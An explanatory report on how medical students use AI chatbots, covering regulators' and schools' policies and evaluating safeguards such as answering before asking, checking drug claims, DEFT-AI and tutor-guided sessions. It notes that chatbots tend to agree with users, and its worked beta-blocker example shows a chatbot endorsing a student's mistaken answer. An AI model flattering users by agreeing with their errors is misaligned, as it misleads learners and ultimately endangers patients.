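OpenEvidence receives more than a million questions a day from US doctors, according to Feng and colleagues. The company also claims that over 40% of US doctors use it daily, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. Most of the examples that Feng and colleagues published are requests for a fact or a recommendation. One doctor asked what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, and another asked how soon after childbirth to repeat a blood sugar test. A few are closer to what a student might ask, such as why some drugs for Parkinson's disease cause nausea.

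To answer a question about treatment from the research, someone has to find the trials, judge which ones to trust, decide whether they apply to the patient and weigh any disagreement. OpenEvidence does all of this and presents the result in a few paragraphs. A doctor with a patient waiting needs that answer and has usually had years of practice at these steps, but a student still needs the practice. In July 2026 OpenEvidence also introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives each answer a letter grade for the strength of its evidence. The grade could help a doctor in a hurry, but judging the strength of evidence is one of the skills that medical students are supposed to learn.

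Students have always learned from other people's syntheses, such as textbook chapters, though, and nobody expects a second-year student to read every trial on blood pressure. A synthesis can also teach reasoning if it explains why one trial counts for more than another. Students could first read two of the trials and write their own conclusion, then compare it with the tool's.

Clinicians don't seem to use AI for long discussions. In a randomised trial that formed part of Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for real cases. When they used the study's GPT-5.4 assistant, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges (a message and its reply) per case. Their plans were better than those of doctors without AI, but they often left out good advice that the assistant had given. The trial did not test what the doctors had learned, but a student who used a tool in the same way would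 get an answer with little teaching.

Rodman, who uses both kinds of tool, looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion. He can judge the replies because he is an experienced doctor. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Palmer that doctors typically start by asking OpenEvidence questions they can already answer, to decide how far to trust it. He said they can do this "because they went to medical school". Students can test a tool this way on topics they have mastered, but not on those they need it to teach them.

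## What safeguards are available, and do they work?

Medical schools and researchers have proposed many safeguards, from rules on when students may use chatbots to step-by-step methods for checking answers. There is little evidence that any of them helps students catch a chatbot's errors.

### What official bodies ask for

The Association of American Medical Colleges last revised its *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 31 July 2025. Its seven principles for schools include keeping human judgement central, disclosing AI use, giving all students equal access to AI tools and evaluating those tools often. They do not settle whether a student may revise with ChatGPT. The association deliberately left the principles flexible so that each school could adapt them.

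The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has an undated guidance page, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, that holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI but has no rules on how students may study. The Medical Schools Council's *Medical schools to prepare students with AI and data science skills* (2025) lists areas in which new UK doctors should be competent, including AI and data governance. According to Pulse's *Medical schools told to teach future doctors how to use artificial intelligence*, the council called it "essential" to teach students how to use AI and wants graduates to be able to describe its basic principles. A student could describe those principles without ever having checked a chatbot's answer.

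Six other UK regulators addressed the problem more directly in a joint statement on AI in education in February 2026. They regulate vets (the RCVS), pharmacists, opticians, osteopaths, chiropractors and several other professions. They want students to say where and how they use AI, and to learn to identify inaccurate or misleading content in its responses, but they leave the teaching methods to each school. The GMC did not sign the statement. In September, the Professional Standards Authority (PSA, 2026), which oversees the UK's health regulators, made a broader commitment with 38 regulators and registers to develop shared principles for AI in healthcare.

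The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large models describes ways they could be useful in medical education, such as playing a patient with a rare disease. It also warns that false answers could lower the quality of that education, and that people may trust the computer's judgement over their own. Its recommendations are mainly for governments, developers and health services, so it leaves decisions about how students revise to their schools.

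### Rules at medical schools

Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy for the MD Program*, which the school approved on 26 June 2025, allows students to use AI to summarise topics, clarify difficult concepts and write practice questions. The university offers free access to paid models and to a tutor that answers only from teachers' materials. But it tells students to avoid AI in compulsory team-based sessions, when working out possible diagnoses and when writing patient notes, and it bans them from entering patient information into any AI tool.

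The University of British Columbia in Canada puts more weight on what students can do at the end of each year. *Position Statement on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Yee, 2026) sets out the university's position as of 26 February 2026. Yee discloses using AI for the statement's first draft. Students must reach each year's standards without AI. They must disclose any use of it in assignments, and may not use it at all for assignments on Indigenous cultural safety. At that point, the university had not yet written its detailed list of acceptable and prohibited uses, or a procedure for disputes between students and supervisors.

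Both universities want students to be able to reason without AI. Boston tries to protect the practice of reasoning, which is hard to do once students leave the classroom. British Columbia's standard is easier to enforce, because a school can test students without AI, but a student who has relied too much on a chatbot may not discover this until the test. Yee also encourages students to use tools that cite research directly, which makes answers easier to check, though students still need to check them.

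Some schools' rules focus on clinical work. AACOM's *School of Medicine Policy on Student Use of Generative AI in UME*, apparently a template for US osteopathic schools, prohibits students on clinical placements from using public chatbots to write patient notes. It also asks teachers to state what AI use they allow in each course.

Written rules also do not guarantee that students are trained. At the University of East Anglia in the UK, AI teaching covers the risk of hallucination but is optional and offered only in the first year, according to the university's March 2026 freedom of information response, *Generative AI policies in Medicine programmes*.

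### Should schools ban chatbots, permit them or supervise their use?

The best argument for a ban is that beginners need to practise reasoning and are the least able to judge a chatbot's answer. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. A ban is also simple, and a teacher can enforce it in a seminar or an exam.

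A school's ban on chatbots is much harder to enforce at home, where students do most of their revision. Extending the ban there may mostly stop students from admitting that they use chatbots. It would also deprive them of explanations that seem to help a little, on average.

Allowing students to use chatbots avoids both problems, but it doesn't teach them to check an answer. Che and Liu think a strict ban may be unrealistic, but that unstructured permission also fails because a teacher who sees only the finished work can't tell what the student did. Similarly, Hill says in a set of teaching slides, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, that trainee doctors use AI "badly — and privately" if their teachers never demonstrate it.

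Supervised use should let a teacher correct mistakes in both the chatbot's answer and the student's reasoning, but it takes staff time, and many teachers would need training themselves. A school could combine approaches by banning chatbots in sessions meant for practising diagnosis, permitting them for explanations at home and supervising a few sessions on how to check their answers.

### Methods for safer use

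Six safeguards are available to students and teachers who use chatbots. The evidence for them varies, and none has been shown to help medical students detect errors.

| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answering before asking | Indirect, from trials of learning and of advice-taking |
| Checking drug claims against set sources | Proposal without a classroom test |
| Verifying one "atomic sentence" at a time | Acceptability only, among 18 health professionals |
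| Teacher-guided sessions | Short-term learning and acceptability, among 87 students |
| Using chatbot errors as teaching material | Proposal without results |
| DEFT-AI questions for supervisors | Proposal that draws on a literature review |

### Answering before asking

One safeguard is for the student to write an answer from memory, with a reason, before asking the chatbot. The student then compares the two answers and looks up any disagreement in a textbook or guideline. Leaving the student's own answer out of the prompt makes sense because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

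This method is a form of retrieval practice, so it should help students remember. Che and Liu warn that students may skip the effort of recall if a tool gives them the full answer too early, and suggest asking for hints in stages. Students in the Indian study of this method improved, but the study had no comparison group without ChatGPT.

Students may also find it easier to resist a wrong answer if they already have their own. Kıyak and colleagues' students had already chosen a diagnosis and mostly kept it, whereas Teng and colleagues' students had not and usually followed the misleading explanations. Neither trial tested this directly, though, and writing an answer first does not help a student who sticks to a wrong one.

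### Checking drug claims against set sources

Che and Liu propose a five-step process for pharmacology coursework in which teachers allow AI:

1. Define the task, and record the tool, the prompt and the parts of the answer used.
2. Check the important drug claims against sources that the teacher has chosen.
3. Rebuild the mechanism as a chain of causes, from the drug's target to its benefits and risks.
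4. Test the answer against the patient's age, other illnesses and other medicines.
5. Revise the answer, and note what changed and why.

The second step matches each kind of claim with a kind of source, so it is more specific than advice to "check the facts".

| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| How a drug works | Course textbook, lecture notes or an assigned review |
| Dose, warnings and contraindications | Official drug label |
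| Which treatment to choose | Current clinical guideline or local protocol |
| Interactions and monitoring | Drug-information database |
| A new or disputed claim | Original studies and good reviews |

If two sources disagree about a contraindication (a reason not to give a patient a particular drug), the student records both statements with their dates and decides which source is more current and specific. If that doesn't settle it, the student asks the teacher. This prevents students from choosing a source because it agrees with the chatbot.

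Teachers would mark each step separately, so a polished final answer could not make up for missing checks. This should reduce the incentive to hide AI use, although a student could still ask a chatbot to invent the record of checks. Che and Liu did not try the process in a classroom, and they wrote the sample student answers themselves. It is unknown whether students would learn more from it or how much work it would create for teachers.

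### Verifying one claim at a time

A chatbot's paragraph can mix supported and unsupported claims, and a reader who finds support for one may accept the rest. The atomic sentence method separates them. Liu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*, describe how it works for people writing about research:

1. Collect the papers and read them, then load them into Google's NotebookLM.
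2. Use it to draft statements of no more than 25 words, each understandable on its own.
3. Label each statement with its author, year, page and role, such as "finding" or "limitation".
4. Open the original paper and check that it supports the statement.
5. Discard any statement that fails, and write only from those that remain.

SourceCheckup splits answers in much the same way, but here a person compares each statement with its source. Discarding statements that fail this check suits a research paper, where every claim needs a source, but is probably too strict for revision, when a student can look for the missing support elsewhere.

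In December 2025, Liu and colleagues taught the method to 18 health professionals in Taiwan over two days and about 16 hours. All 18 finished the workshop and said they would recommend it, and their median rating was 10 out of 10. Eleven left with a better-defined research topic.

These results show that busy professionals, most of whom had signed up voluntarily, liked the workshop. The researchers did not include students, measure whether participants cited sources more accurately, or count how many statements participants discarded. The workshop's 16 hours also covered literature searching, research questions and writing, so the central habit of comparing one short claim with one source takes less time to learn.

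### Teacher-guided sessions

*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* (Randombage, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared guided and independent use of ChatGPT among 87 final-year students in Sri Lanka. In a 90-minute session on obstetrics and gynaecology, a tutor gave 59 students prompts that matched the learning objectives and helped them interpret and criticise the answers. The other 28 explored the same material with ChatGPT on their own. Everyone took the same ten-question test before and after.

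Median scores rose from 4 to 7. The guided students improved slightly more, by an estimated 0.36 standard deviations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The reported p value of 0.144 seems to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.29. A study with groups of these sizes would detect a true difference of 0.36 only about a third of the time, so guidance may still help.

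Rotation schedules and availability, not chance, determined which group students joined. Both groups used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT helped, and students may have improved partly because they saw the same questions twice. The study also didn't test whether students could notice when ChatGPT was wrong, which seems to be the skill a tutor is best placed to teach.

The paper associates guidance with higher satisfaction, but it gives no separate ratings for the two groups. Eighty students completed the survey about the guided session, although only 59 were in the guided group, and the paper does not explain the difference. The respondents rated the experience 4.03 out of 5 and their trust in AI's accuracy 3.27.

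Randombage and colleagues hope that a few guided sessions would prepare students to use AI critically on their own, which would make the method practical for schools with few teachers. However, they did not follow the students after the session.

### Using chatbot errors as teaching material

A teacher can also turn errors into an exercise. *Implementing Large Language Models to Support Misconception-Based Collaborative Learning* (Cheah, Shorey and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a model to generate mistakes that students are likely to make. Students first look for the mistake on their own and justify their choice. They then compare their reasoning in small groups, and each group presents its correction to the class.

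In one example, GPT-4o produced the misconception that having dengue once guarantees long-term immunity. But there are four types of dengue virus, and infection with one gives lasting protection only against that type. Students have to understand this immunity to explain why the statement is false, which they don't have to do if they are simply told that it is.

The exercise builds on "refutation text", a teaching method that states a common mistake, marks it as wrong and explains the correct idea. Cheah and colleagues cite research suggesting that refutation text helps even students with little background knowledge, but they report no results for their own version. Groups can also agree on a wrong answer, so a teacher still has to review what they conclude.

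The exercise may not prepare students well for ordinary chats, because it tells them in advance that the statement contains a mistake and a chatbot doesn't. Teachers could make the exercise more realistic by mixing in correct statements without revealing how many there are. This would also show whether students had started to reject everything.

### DEFT-AI

DEFT-AI is a set of prompts for doctors who supervise students and trainees. Abdulnour and colleagues introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2025. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Suppose a student has used a chatbot to list possible causes of a patient's breathlessness. Going by Hill's summary of the steps, the conversation might run as follows:

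- **Diagnosis:** The supervisor asks what the student thought was wrong before using the chatbot, and what the student typed.
- **Evidence:** The student gives findings for and against the leading diagnosis, and explains whether they read the sources that the chatbot cited.
- **Feedback:** The student identifies where their own reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which was right.
- **Teaching:** The supervisor explains the reasoning the student missed and how to check this kind of answer.
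- **AI recommendation:** The supervisor advises the student on how to use AI next time.

The questions about the student's own thinking come first because a good list from a chatbot can hide that the student had no idea. They also show whether the student left out something important, such as a recent flight, which would make a blood clot in the lung more likely.

Abdulnour and colleagues based the framework on a review of more than 70 publications, rather than on a trial, according to Medical Brief. *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, a teaching resource from the University of California, San Francisco, presents it as a way to prevent deskilling, which is an aim rather than a finding. The framework needs no new software, so a supervisor could start using it immediately. A student revising alone can still ask themselves the questions about evidence and about where the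 two answers differ.

### A full check of one answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether a beta-blocker would suit a 45-year-old with asthma and high blood pressure, an imaginary patient from Che and Liu's example. Che and Liu also invented the chatbot's answer below. The times are rough estimates for a student who has the sources at hand.

| Step | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | "Yes, a beta-1 selective one, because it spares the airways" | 2 |
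| Ask the chatbot and read its answer | Metoprolol is suitable and "generally safe for patients with asthma" | 2 |
| Pick out the claims that matter | It lowers blood pressure, it is safe in asthma and it suits this patient | 1 |
| Check the mechanism in the textbook | Correct: blocking beta-1 receptors in the heart and kidneys lowers blood pressure | 3 |
| Check asthma safety in the drug label and a review | Overstated: the risk is lower but still present | 4 |
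| Check the choice of treatment in the guideline | Wrong for this patient: other drugs come first | 5 |
| Write a corrected note | See below | 3 |
| **Total** | | **20** |

The corrected note might read: "A beta-blocker would lower this patient's blood pressure, but the usual first choices are an ACE inhibitor or ARB, a calcium-channel blocker or a thiazide-type diuretic. If a heart condition later calls for a beta-blocker, a selective one may be an option if used with care. Selective beta-blockers are less risky in asthma than non-selective ones, but they can still narrow the airways and make a reliever inhaler less effective, especially at higher doses."

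In this example, the chatbot agreed with the student's mistake. A student who looked up only disagreements with the chatbot would have stopped after four minutes, more confident in a wrong answer. The textbook would not have exposed the problem either, because the account of how the drug lowers blood pressure was correct. The student needed the label and the guideline to find the error.

### Does checking take too long?

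One objection to checking every answer is that the student might as well not use a chatbot. Fully checking ten answers at 20 minutes each would take 200 minutes, which is more than the average of 186 minutes a day that students in the US diary study spent on all their studying.

Most of those checks would also find no error. If 3% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and each claim takes four minutes to check, a student would need an average of 133 minutes to find one error (4 ÷ 0.03). That is a reasonable use of time for a dose the student may one day prescribe, but a poor use of time for the origin of a minor muscle.

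The usual reply is to check answers more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Che and Liu consider questions about drug information the riskiest, and they suggest that students in large classes check only three key claims, draw one chain of causes and write a 100-word note. A student working alone might fully check one answer out of ten and spend two minutes on a single claim from each of three others, which would take 26 minutes in total. This may still use up any time the chatbot saved, but some of it is useful study because the student reads a guideline and rewrites an explanation.

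Checking high-stakes claims more carefully works only if students can recognise them. Doses and contraindications are easy to recognise, even on an unfamiliar topic, because they come with numbers or words such as "safe" and "avoid". High-stakes claims about mechanisms are harder to recognise, because a serious error, such as reversing insulin's effect on potassium, can look like a harmless detail. The direction of a mechanism's main effect is therefore worth checking quickly in the textbook whenever later topics will build on it.

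A simpler safeguard for doses and contraindications is to go straight to the official drug information. Students have to check it anyway, so asking the chatbot first saves no time.
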